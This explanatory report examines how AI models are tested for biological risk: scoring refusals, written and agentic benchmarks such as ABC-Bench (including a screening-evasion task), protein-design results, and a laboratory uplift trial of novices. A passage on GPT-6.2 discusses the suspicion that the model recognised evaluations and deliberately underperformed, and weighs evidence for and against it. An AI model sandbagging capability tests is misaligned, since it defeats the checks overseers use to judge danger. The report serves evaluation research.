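Models decline some of the questions on these tests, and testers have to decide what a refusal is worth. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 25. There are at least three ways to score it:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Against an 80% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw: a refusal earns nothing | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% | Below |
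| Answered questions only | 60 ÷ 75 | 80% | Exactly on it |
| Refusal-adjusted: a refusal counts as correct | (60 + 25) ÷ 100 | 85% | Above |

Each rule makes a different assumption about how the model would have done on the 25 unanswered questions. The raw score assumes it would have got them all wrong, and the refusal-adjusted score assumes it would have got them all right. Scoring only the answered questions assumes it would have done equally well on the rest. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

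OpenAI publishes raw and refusal-adjusted scores. SecureBio leaves out refused questions and calls the result "refusal-corrected", which is easy to confuse with OpenAI's adjustment. SecureBio's method can inflate the score of a model that refuses selectively. In one earlier assessment, SecureBio found that only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on human pathogens and molecular biology than the model it was testing. Those two models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in these sets. Their scores on the remaining questions can't show whether they were better at biology or had refused the questions they would have found hardest.

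In OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the choice of rule changes the result of the tacit-knowledge test that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific. The test's threshold is 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6, the version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations, scored 78.3% raw and 85.0% adjusted, as Infobae reported. OpenAI relied on the adjusted score, which put the model over the threshold on three of the four High tests, and kept the High classification.

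Rosalind-6's published adjusted score is 85.0%, which is 2.7 points lower than the sum of its raw score (78.3%) and its refusal rate (9.4%). For Astra, the gap is 2.5 points, since its raw score of 63.3% and refusal rate of 29.2% add up to 92.5%, but OpenAI gives its adjusted score as 90.0%. The most likely explanation is that the raw score and the refusal rate count different things. According to Infobae, the raw score comes from asking each question 32 times and grading the most frequent answer. If the refusal rate is instead the share of all individual attempts that the model refused, adding the two figures counts some questions twice.

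Here is an invented example with four questions and 32 attempts at each:

| Question | Right | Wrong | Refused | Raw mark | Adjusted mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 24 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The raw score is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The model refused 40 of its 128 attempts, or about 31%, and adding this to the raw score gives 81%. But the adjusted score is 3 out of 4, or 75%, because only the mark for question C changes. The refusals on question B don't affect the score because the model had already earned that mark, and those on question D don't because most of the attempts were wrong.

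The comparison between Astra and Rosalind-6 also gives a rare check on the adjustment. The two models have the same weights, so an adjustment that recovered their underlying ability should give them roughly the same score. Instead, Astra's adjusted score is 90.0% and Rosalind-6's is 85.0%. Astra scores higher because it refuses more, and the adjustment counts every question it mostly refuses as correct, including any it would have got wrong. Differences in how the two products are set up might explain part of the gap, but the adjusted score is best read as an upper limit on what the model can do. That limit is most useful when it is low. On the ProtocolQA questions, for instance, Astra's adjusted score was 45.4%, so it would have missed the threshold even if it had got every refused question right.

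### What high and low scores can establish

Developers mostly use written tests as rule-out tests, on which a low score is reassuring but a high score does not establish danger. Anyone helping a novice through difficult laboratory work would need to know how to troubleshoot it, so a model without that knowledge probably can't help much. A model that has it might still fail to help, because the novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Ho and Berg consider a poor result a good sign that the model adds little risk, but call a good result "highly ambiguous".

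A high score is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous if many harmless models would also get one. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and assumes that any model with the capability would pass the test. If only 20% of models without it would pass, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, from 1:9 to 5:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 36%. If 95% of models without it would pass, a pass raises the probability only to about 10.5%.

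The second case is the effect of saturation on a test. Ho and Berg compared models' results on a range of published biology tests and found that most models were below the human experts in early 2023 but clearly above them by mid-2025. The VCT was an exception to this saturation at the time, since models had passed the experts but were still far from full marks. The best models score about 61%, so the test can still be used to tell stronger models from weaker ones. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, which is only 31% on OpenAI's virology test. Astra's raw score was 55.8%, so OpenAI's next flagship model would fall below the threshold only if it were much worse at virology.

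A low score is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability, and a model may perform worse when it detects that it is being tested.

A different problem, contamination, makes scores too high. It occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer without working it out. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk but also prevents outsiders from checking the questions' quality. SecureBio can check for contamination using its reserve of unshared questions.

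Another approach is to ask about results that nobody has published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's exploratory test of this kind, Bio-Probe. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026. The model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can't have memorised the outcome unless somebody leaked it. However, 21 results are too few to distinguish between two good models with any confidence, and each result stops being useful when its owner publishes it.

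### The dispute over saturated tests

Ho and Berg argued that the tests in use in mid-2025 did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models were quickly approaching the maximum scores on published question sets, and nobody knew how large the gap was between doing well on them and succeeding in real work. Most of the other evaluations were described in too little detail for outsiders to interpret.

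Ho and Berg then considered two objections from people who doubt that language models add much biological risk. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which no multiple-choice test can measure. They thought this objection was fair but somewhat exaggerated. Virologists who discuss the risks don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge is about judgement, which a written question can test. The second objection is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They replied that many people already have access to one, and that some attacks might not need it.

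They concluded that the danger remained plausible but unproven after the tests. They thought Anthropic had been largely justified in adopting stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out the danger. They gave more weight to the VCT than to the other question sets because it is difficult and focuses on practical virology, but they remained sceptical that multiple-choice results could show whether a model would help someone in the real world.

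SecureBio responds that each test is meant to measure only part of the risk. Cai said that each one covers a single capability, such as troubleshooting or the use of biological software. Evaluators can combine the tests relevant to a particular kind of attack and change the combination if the threat changes. Cai agreed that many tests were close to saturated and said that SecureBio was working on harder ones that go beyond human expert performance. SecureBio has also built tests in which AI agents carry out biological tasks, and has checked some of the resulting protocols in a laboratory.

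This is a good answer to the complaint that a particular test is too narrow, but it doesn't fully answer Ho and Berg, whose main worry was the obstacles that no written test covers. If an attack requires six things and the tests cover four of them, a perfect score on all four still doesn't show whether the attack would succeed. The main change since their article is that models now outscore experts by a wider margin. This makes it harder to argue that the models lack the knowledge, but it gives no new information about the physical obstacles.

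### Combining scores into an index

SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines results from several biology tests into a single number. An index makes it easier to track progress over several years and reduces the influence of any one lucky result or badly designed test. It can also keep rising after one of its tests has saturated, as long as models can still improve on the others.

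A combined score hides differences between subjects. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, improved on virology and human pathogens but got worse on molecular biology and specialised knowledge. In a simple average, these gains and losses would partly cancel out, and the model might appear hardly to have changed. A biosecurity expert would want to know about the improvement on pathogens regardless of the other scores.

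Averaging also lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another. A model that scores 90% on troubleshooting and 30% on design has the same average as one that scores 60% on both. The first might be much more useful to a novice trying to follow a known method, and the second might be better for someone whose plan needs a moderate amount of both skills. Which model is more dangerous depends on what the attacker most needs help with, which the average doesn't measure.

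### Tests of refusal

Some written tests instead count refusal as the right response to a dangerous question. One is SecureBio's BioTIER, which has 542 prompts written by biologists with doctorates. It has one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts.

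Refusal tests measure a model's safeguards, so a high refusal score is not evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model with no knowledge of biology could refuse every hazardous prompt, and so could the model with the most knowledge of virology, if its developer had added strict filters. A developer therefore can't use a high refusal score to argue for a lower capability classification.

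Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, it tracked models from ten developers. Most of the results were flat, but in early November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. Anthropic had probably loosened its filters, since the model had presumably not learned more biology in the meantime. A system card from the model's launch would not include this change.

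It can also be unclear whether a model has refused. In one of SecureBio's tests, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped with that. SecureBio accepted that this could reduce the direct risk, but warned that the user might be able to apply the same advice to the original material. A marker who looked only for an explicit refusal would record full compliance, while one who checked whether the dangerous material was still there might record a success for the safeguards.

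## Tests of biological design, agents and simulated laboratories

A model that can explain how to fix an experiment may still be unable to design one, write the software for it or notice that its own result is wrong. Evaluators check for these abilities with agentic tests, in which they give an AI agent a task, a workspace and tools such as a programming environment and web search. The agent works through many steps to produce something, such as a program or a DNA design, which the evaluators check. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) cites software engineering as an early model for this approach, because agents were already repairing real bugs in public code.

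### ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench, short for Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, is SecureBio's main test of this kind, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have used its tasks to test their models. Each of the three tasks corresponds to a step on one possible path to a hazardous DNA sequence:

- Fragment design: the agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join together.
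- Screening evasion: the agent tries to design pieces that suppliers' safety checks would miss. SecureBio has not published the prompt.
- Robot programming: the agent writes code for a robot that measures and mixes small volumes of liquid, so that the robot can join DNA fragments.

A program scores the results. For the robot task, it runs the agent's code in a simulator and checks whether the volumes, equipment and sequence of steps are right. Scoring this way is fast and repeatable, and needs no human or AI judge. An agent gets partial credit for each requirement it meets.

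Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. The experts had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI.

| Task | Experts' average | Range of model scores | Models that refused at least half the time |
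| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment design | 33% (12 experts) | 70–100% | 3 of 8 |
| Screening evasion | 22% (13 experts) | 39–78% | 4 of 8 |
| Robot programming | 20% (9 experts) | 51–100% | None |

The scores leave out refused attempts, so the range for screening evasion covers only four models. Liu and colleagues think the models did better on the other two tasks because the methods and the robot's programming language are well documented. Screening evasion has no published protocol, so an agent has to come up with something new.

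The paper's main finding is that all the tested models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. This can't be quite right, since three models refused every attempt at screening evasion and have no score on that task. The median expert was also very easy to beat. On fragment design, a model that scored 76% ranked above 11 of the 12 experts, while one that scored 75% ranked above only seven, so four experts must have scored about 75%. A model with a perfect score also ranked above only 11, so the twelfth expert must have had a perfect score too. The 12 experts averaged 33%, which is a total of 4 points if a perfect score counts as 1. These five experts account for all 4 points (4 × 0.75 + 1), so the other seven must have scored zero or very close to it.

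The experts therefore split into those who could not do the task and those who did it about as well as several of the models. The results for screening evasion were similar. The lowest model score was 39%, above the experts' average of 22%, but six of the 13 experts scored at least 39%.

Many of the failures probably came from programming. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors before marking, but still counted mistakes in a program's logic. They acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, and that the experts might have done better with early feedback. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that screening evasion may be the most relevant comparison for biosecurity, because it depends more on biological creativity and the experts were most competitive on it.

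In June 2025, SecureBio also tested the robot task in a physical laboratory. It used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that was among the most capable at the time, and a commercial kit that came with its own test fragment of DNA. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and webcam photographs of the robot, and the model wrote the code. When the code failed to load, the assistant passed back the error message and the model corrected the code. Once the code loaded, it ran without further changes. SecureBio ran the test three times, and DNA sequencing confirmed a correct result each time.

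Three successes don't establish a reliable success rate. A method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). People also did some of the work, including putting the finished DNA into bacteria to check it. But the experiment did show that the code could work outside a simulator.

Surprisingly, the model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues think this was because the model didn't always check its code in the simulator, even though it could have. In the laboratory, the assistant kept returning errors to the model until the code loaded. A person with no programming skill could have done that, so the simulated score may understate what the model could do for such a person.

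SecureBio describes the three tasks as a narrow slice of what an attacker would need, and says the results do not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

### How the choice of test affects the result

Agentic tests involve more decisions than written ones, and those decisions can change what a score means. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, a paper that draws on its team's own evaluations, argues that policymakers often receive results without a clear account of these decisions. It says they matter at five stages: defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting the test. It calls agentic evaluations "promising, but interpretation-sensitive". ABC-Bench illustrates most of these issues.

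How well models compare with human experts depends on who counts as an expert. Liu and colleagues chose biologists who could program, and note that there is no agreed definition. If they had chosen people who design DNA every day and let them use their usual software, the human average would probably have been much higher, and the same model scores would have looked less impressive.

The rules of a test also affect what it measures. Giving an agent only one attempt means it has to catch its own mistakes, which is better for estimating what it can do alone. If a helper gives it error messages, it doesn't have to catch them itself, and the test is better for estimating what the agent can do with a person.

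Partial credit can be especially misleading. Suppose a design is useless unless it meets all four of its requirements. Agent A meets three of the four every time, so it scores 75% but never produces a working design. Agent B meets all four in half of its attempts and none in the rest. It scores only 50%, but it is the greater concern because half of its designs work.

A score of zero is ambiguous as well. *BIABench* (2026), a test in which agents analyse microscope images for ordinary research, records whether each agent delivered a result, delivered nothing, crashed or triggered the provider's safety filter. For nearly worthless results, it also records whether the agent claimed to have finished the job. The same distinctions would be useful in misuse testing, where a crash and a refusal have very different implications.

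Some developers report refusals separately. xAI says that its Grok 4.6 model refused 59.2% of the tasks designed to probe for misuse and completed 64.8% of routine biological tasks. According to xAI, no other model it compared scored above 50% on both measures, though Grok still did not refuse about two in five of the misuse tasks.

Refusals also make ABC-Bench less informative about the newest models. SecureBio worded the screening-evasion prompt to conceal its purpose, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, never refused it. Two of the newer Claude models and GPT-5.4 recognised the problem and refused every time. Refusing is good behaviour in a product, but it leaves evaluators without a score unless they have a helpful-only version of the model.

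Even with fewer restrictions, the results can be hard to interpret. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after OpenAI had switched off the model's biological content filters. The model exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's written tests, but SecureBio called the agentic results strong "albeit less conclusive".

### Newer tests in the GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes several tests that require more scientific judgement or longer independent work than ABC-Bench does. Turner quotes the card's descriptions of three, none of which involves making a dangerous organism.

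The first is Bio-Probe, in which the model forecasts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. OpenAI uses it to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test. Good forecasts would let anyone with limited time and materials skip the experiments most likely to fail.

The usual measure for forecasts like these is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the hypothesis is supported and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answered 50% would get 0.25. With only 21 experiments, changing the outcome of one 80% forecast from success to failure would raise this model's average by 0.60 ÷ 21, or about 0.03. A small difference between two models could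 therefore be due to one or two lucky forecasts.

EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and implement new prediction methods in computational biology. The tasks involve enzymes, molecular properties, protein stability, gene regulation, and the relationship between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate, so it makes sense to measure creativity directly.

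A model gets one mark for how accurately its method predicts results it hasn't seen, and another for how new the method is. Separate marks make sense because a model could score well on accuracy with a standard method, or on novelty with a strange and useless one. Accuracy is easy to calculate, but novelty is harder to judge because the grader has to know what others have already tried, and may mistake an unfamiliar method for a new one.

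Sequitur Research ran the most ambitious of the three tests. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its initial findings. This would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once a run had started.

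Sequitur uses harmless organisms as proxies for dangerous ones, so that it can test planning and troubleshooting without creating a record of how to modify a pathogen. Any such proxy is limited, because a dangerous organism may be harder to work with, or experiments with it may fail in different ways.

The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a garage. It is much closer to the scenario in one part of OpenAI's Critical threshold, in which a model connected to laboratory equipment could carry out the whole process of creating a threat. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on Sequitur's test would indicate concerning uplift, so even a very large improvement would not automatically change the model's classification.

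Simulations have their own sources of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a general critique of agentic tests, argues that flaws in the task, the simulated world and the marking compound each other. In its example, a test loses 30% of its valid signal at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, leaving 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The numbers are illustrative and don't come from biology, and the calculation assumes the three losses are independent. But the concern is reasonable for a simulated laboratory, where a model could succeed because the simulator leaves out a common problem, or fail because the simulator rejects something that would have worked.

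### Why the results for GPT-6.2 disagree

In Mowshowitz's account of the system card, Sequitur found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra, while the results from OpenAI and SecureBio were mixed. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, but there are at least three other explanations, the most important of which is the length of the tasks.

A small improvement at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long project. Suppose a laboratory project has 50 steps and a model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it will complete the project 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, that rises to 61%. A one-point improvement would be too small to distinguish from random variation on most written tests, but it would look like a large gain in Sequitur's simulation.

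This explanation fits other results OpenAI reported. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work with software tools, and 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work. If most of the progress was in long tasks, Sequitur was best placed to detect it.

The older tests may also have had little room to show progress, since OpenAI suspected two of its four High-level tests were saturated. SecureBio tested several variants with different safeguards, so refusals may have affected some of its scores.

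Mowshowitz's explanation has some support. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz sees hints of deliberate underperformance in SecureBio's results and in work for the UK AI Security Institute. The model also did well on the tests that looked harmless, including Sequitur's, as one would expect if it held back only when a task looked dangerous.

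SecureBio's results don't fit this theory well. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on SecureBio's test of human pathogens, an obviously dangerous subject, and got worse on general molecular biology. A model hiding dangerous abilities should have done the reverse. It seems more likely that the model improved most at long tasks and that the small changes on the written tests were partly noise, but deliberate underperformance could still have affected some of the results.

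Evaluators could investigate this with pairs of tasks that require the same skill, only one of which looks dangerous. If a model consistently did worse on the dangerous-looking version without refusing, evaluators would have good reason for suspicion. The comparison would be most convincing on a model without refusal training, where ordinary caution is less likely to explain the difference.

The disagreement matters more for the Critical classification than for the High one, which OpenAI kept in any case. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 belongs at the Critical level but is not confident about this. The outside experts' low opinion of the model's ideas for threats doesn't contradict Sequitur's finding, since a model could be bad at coming up with threats and still be good at carrying out a long experiment that somebody else had planned.

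### Testing biological design tools

Specialised design tools are harder to fit into this system. Most are open-source, and few of their developers seem to publish any assessment of misuse.

OpenAI publishes system cards for GPT-Rosalind, its biology product, but that is a language model covered by the company's usual safety policy. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI reported mainly on biology because the model's other abilities were comparable to those of GPT-5.5. Academic researchers have also done some testing of design tools. Liu and colleagues cite a project that examined whether models trained on DNA would produce sequences resembling those of pathogens.

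SecureBio's ABLE test examines whether a language-model agent can use specialised biological AI tools to complete a protein-design task with both beneficial and harmful applications. The score depends on both the agent and the tools, so a better design tool could raise it even if the language model stayed the same. A better language model could also make an old design tool more useful to someone who doesn't know how to run it.

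*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes sorting biological AI systems into risk tiers based on a combination of their misuse-relevant capabilities, who can get access to them, and how serious the consequences could be. It treats capabilities that directly get around existing safeguards or reduce human oversight as the most consequential. The paper presents the tiers as a rough guide for governance, not a validated scoring system. One advantage of including access is that it allows for cases where a modest tool that anyone can download may deserve more attention than a stronger one behind strict access controls.

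It is difficult to test what a design tool can do because most scores come from a second model, which predicts whether the protein resulting from the tool's proposed sequence will have the intended shape or property. If that prediction is wrong, the score is wrong too. OpenAI retired one of its DNA-design tests for GPT-6 Astra partly for this reason.

Even when a prediction is good, a laboratory also has to be able to make the protein, which then has to fold properly and attach to its target. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*, points out that a protein that attaches may still leave the target's activity unchanged. Researchers would also need to test how selectively it binds, how stable it is and what it does biologically. As OpenAI has noted, people can check mathematical ideas rigorously without experiments, but most advances in biology depend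 on laboratory work.

### From a design to a laboratory result

OpenAI's November 2026 protein-design study, which used medical targets, shows how large the gap can be. The company gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, including some involved in cancer and immune disease, and marked where a small new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model then proposed amino acid sequences to produce those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

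OpenAI's research partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates in a laboratory, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). The computer models had helped to pick all 322, yet almost nine in ten did not bind. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 binders, while another had only one.

The success rate depends partly on how strictly researchers filter the designs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 designs, of which 40 would bind. A laboratory that tested a random selection would expect a success rate of 4%. If a filter selected 100 designs that included 25 of the binders, testing those 100 would give a rate of 25% with the same design model. OpenAI advised caution in comparing its 10.9% success rate with the higher rates in the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, because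 studies differ in how strictly they filter designs and how they define binding.

GPT-6.2 did better when it had more to start from. In another experiment, it proposed new sequences for small proteins that researchers already knew could bind. For one target, 75 of 88 designs worked, but for another, only 8 of 59 did. When it redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that bind their targets, 128 of 182 versions (70%) still showed binding. For three entirely new protein shapes, only 14 of 107 designs (13%) did. Reporting only the antibody result would make the model look about five times as successful as reporting only the result for new shapes.

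Scoring designs by computer gave different results. On 30 design problems from a public benchmark, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model used for the laboratory results, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on computational measures. The internal model may be better than RFdiffusion on predicted shapes, but the figures don't show how many of those designs would work in a laboratory.

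All these results come from OpenAI, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the study. Some researchers question whether language models are learning how proteins work or partly reproducing their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. OpenAI's best evidence against simple memorisation is a pair of sequences that GPT-6.2 proposed for the same new shape. The sequences differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, called the work a proof of feasibility and said key stages still needed specialised systems.

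A success rate of 11% is useful to someone with a laboratory. If every candidate had the same independent chance of working, a team that tested 20 would have a 1 − 0.891²⁰ = 90% chance of finding at least one binder. The real chance would depend heavily on the target, and a binder would still need much more development to become a medicine. Even so, a low success rate is a weak barrier for a well-equipped team that can test many designs, and a much stronger one for a person who can't make or test any.

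## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Uplift trials compare two groups of people who attempt the same tasks, one with AI and one without. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The group with AI did no better overall, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of this design, a trial run by Active Site. To study novices, Active Site recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. Because they had some background in science, they are a fair match for OpenAI's definition of a novice as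 someone with a basic technical background.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. If participants had chosen their own group, the more ambitious ones might have chosen AI, and Active Site couldn't have separated the effect of AI from the effect of ambition. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, which statistical tests can account for.

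The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For the other group, Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally for study help, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so a trial has to use proxy tasks. Active Site's trial had three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. Together they resemble the steps of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had 39 four-hour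 sessions over eight weeks to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

These proxies leave out several parts of a real project. Active Site supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants didn't have to use the product of one task in the next. Hong and colleagues warn that success on the separate tasks doesn't show that someone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

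Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Researchers who choose an outcome after seeing the data can pick the most striking of dozens of measures. Active Site did lower the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original one. It did so before the analysts learned who had been in which group.

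Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Each participant had a secret code and a pseudonym, and two couriers collected the samples. Active Site shuffled the two groups' samples together before assessing them. Without this blinding, a scientist who expected AI to help might have judged a borderline sample from the AI group more leniently.

The Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced a large laboratory study of novices, funded with Sentinel Bio, without naming the organisation that would run it. This is almost certainly the Active Site trial, since the funders, the comparison, the laboratory safety level and the plan for an advisory board to review the results all match. The Forum represents AI developers,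 who might prefer a result showing that their models are harmless. It had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, and Active Site consulted funders on parts of the design. But the blinding and the registered outcome would have made it hard to bias the result.

### What Active Site found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

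| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handle tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keep human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Join pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Produce a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measure RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome, which required the same person to complete all the core tasks. About 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the other core tasks. In the internet group, about nine produced the virus and five of them completed the rest. If two more of the 14 had completed the other tasks, the AI group would have been ahead.

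The clearest sign that AI helped was in keeping cells alive. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Both results need some caution because Active Site tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Four independent tests of a useless tool would show at least one statistically significant benefit 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The second result also excludes people after random assignment, which can unbalance the groups. However, the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

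People with AI tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent evidence, though, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four. A few people who start well can therefore put their group ahead on several steps.

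Because so few people had completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A multiplier of 1 would mean no difference, so the interval runs from a moderate reduction in success to a large increase. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

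### What a trial of this size can detect

A trial's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant difference when there really is one. Power depends on the number of participants, the success rate without AI and the size of the true effect. The usual formula for comparing two success rates is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and p₀ and p₁ are the true success rates without and with AI. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, with a 5% risk of a false positive. For that test z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.842, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 6.18. If 6% succeed without AI and 19% succeed with it:

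n = 6.18 × (0.0564 + 0.1539) ÷ 0.0169 ≈ 77

This is almost exactly the size of Active Site's groups, so AI would have had to roughly triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With a two-sided test, which can also detect a decrease, the rate would have had to reach about 21%.

The formula assumes that the results of repeated trials would follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when success is rare and only four or five people in a group succeed. For this reason, Active Site replaced its planned test with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly but usually requires a slightly larger difference to reach significance. A standard correction for this raises the detectable rate from 19% to about 21%, so "roughly 20%" is a reasonable summary.

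Smaller effects require far more people. With the same 6% base rate, test and power, the formula gives:

| True success rate with AI | Increase | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.4% | 1.4 times | about 1,430 |
| 12% | 2 times | about 280 |
| 19% | 3.2 times | about 77 |
| 27% | 4.5 times | about 36 |

AI may have helped participants even when a trial finds no significant difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An increase of that size would matter a great deal for biosecurity.

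The trial is more informative about large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, so its upper end is about 17%. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably would not have enabled a quarter of such novices to finish, as many specialists had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result before it was known. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, which suggests that they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

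Active Site had made a similar mistake when it planned the trial. It assumed from pilot work that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have been plenty to detect a difference that large. Much of the error came from the DNA task, which Active Site expected 58.5% of the internet group to complete, but only 18% did.

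### Why the AI group did no better

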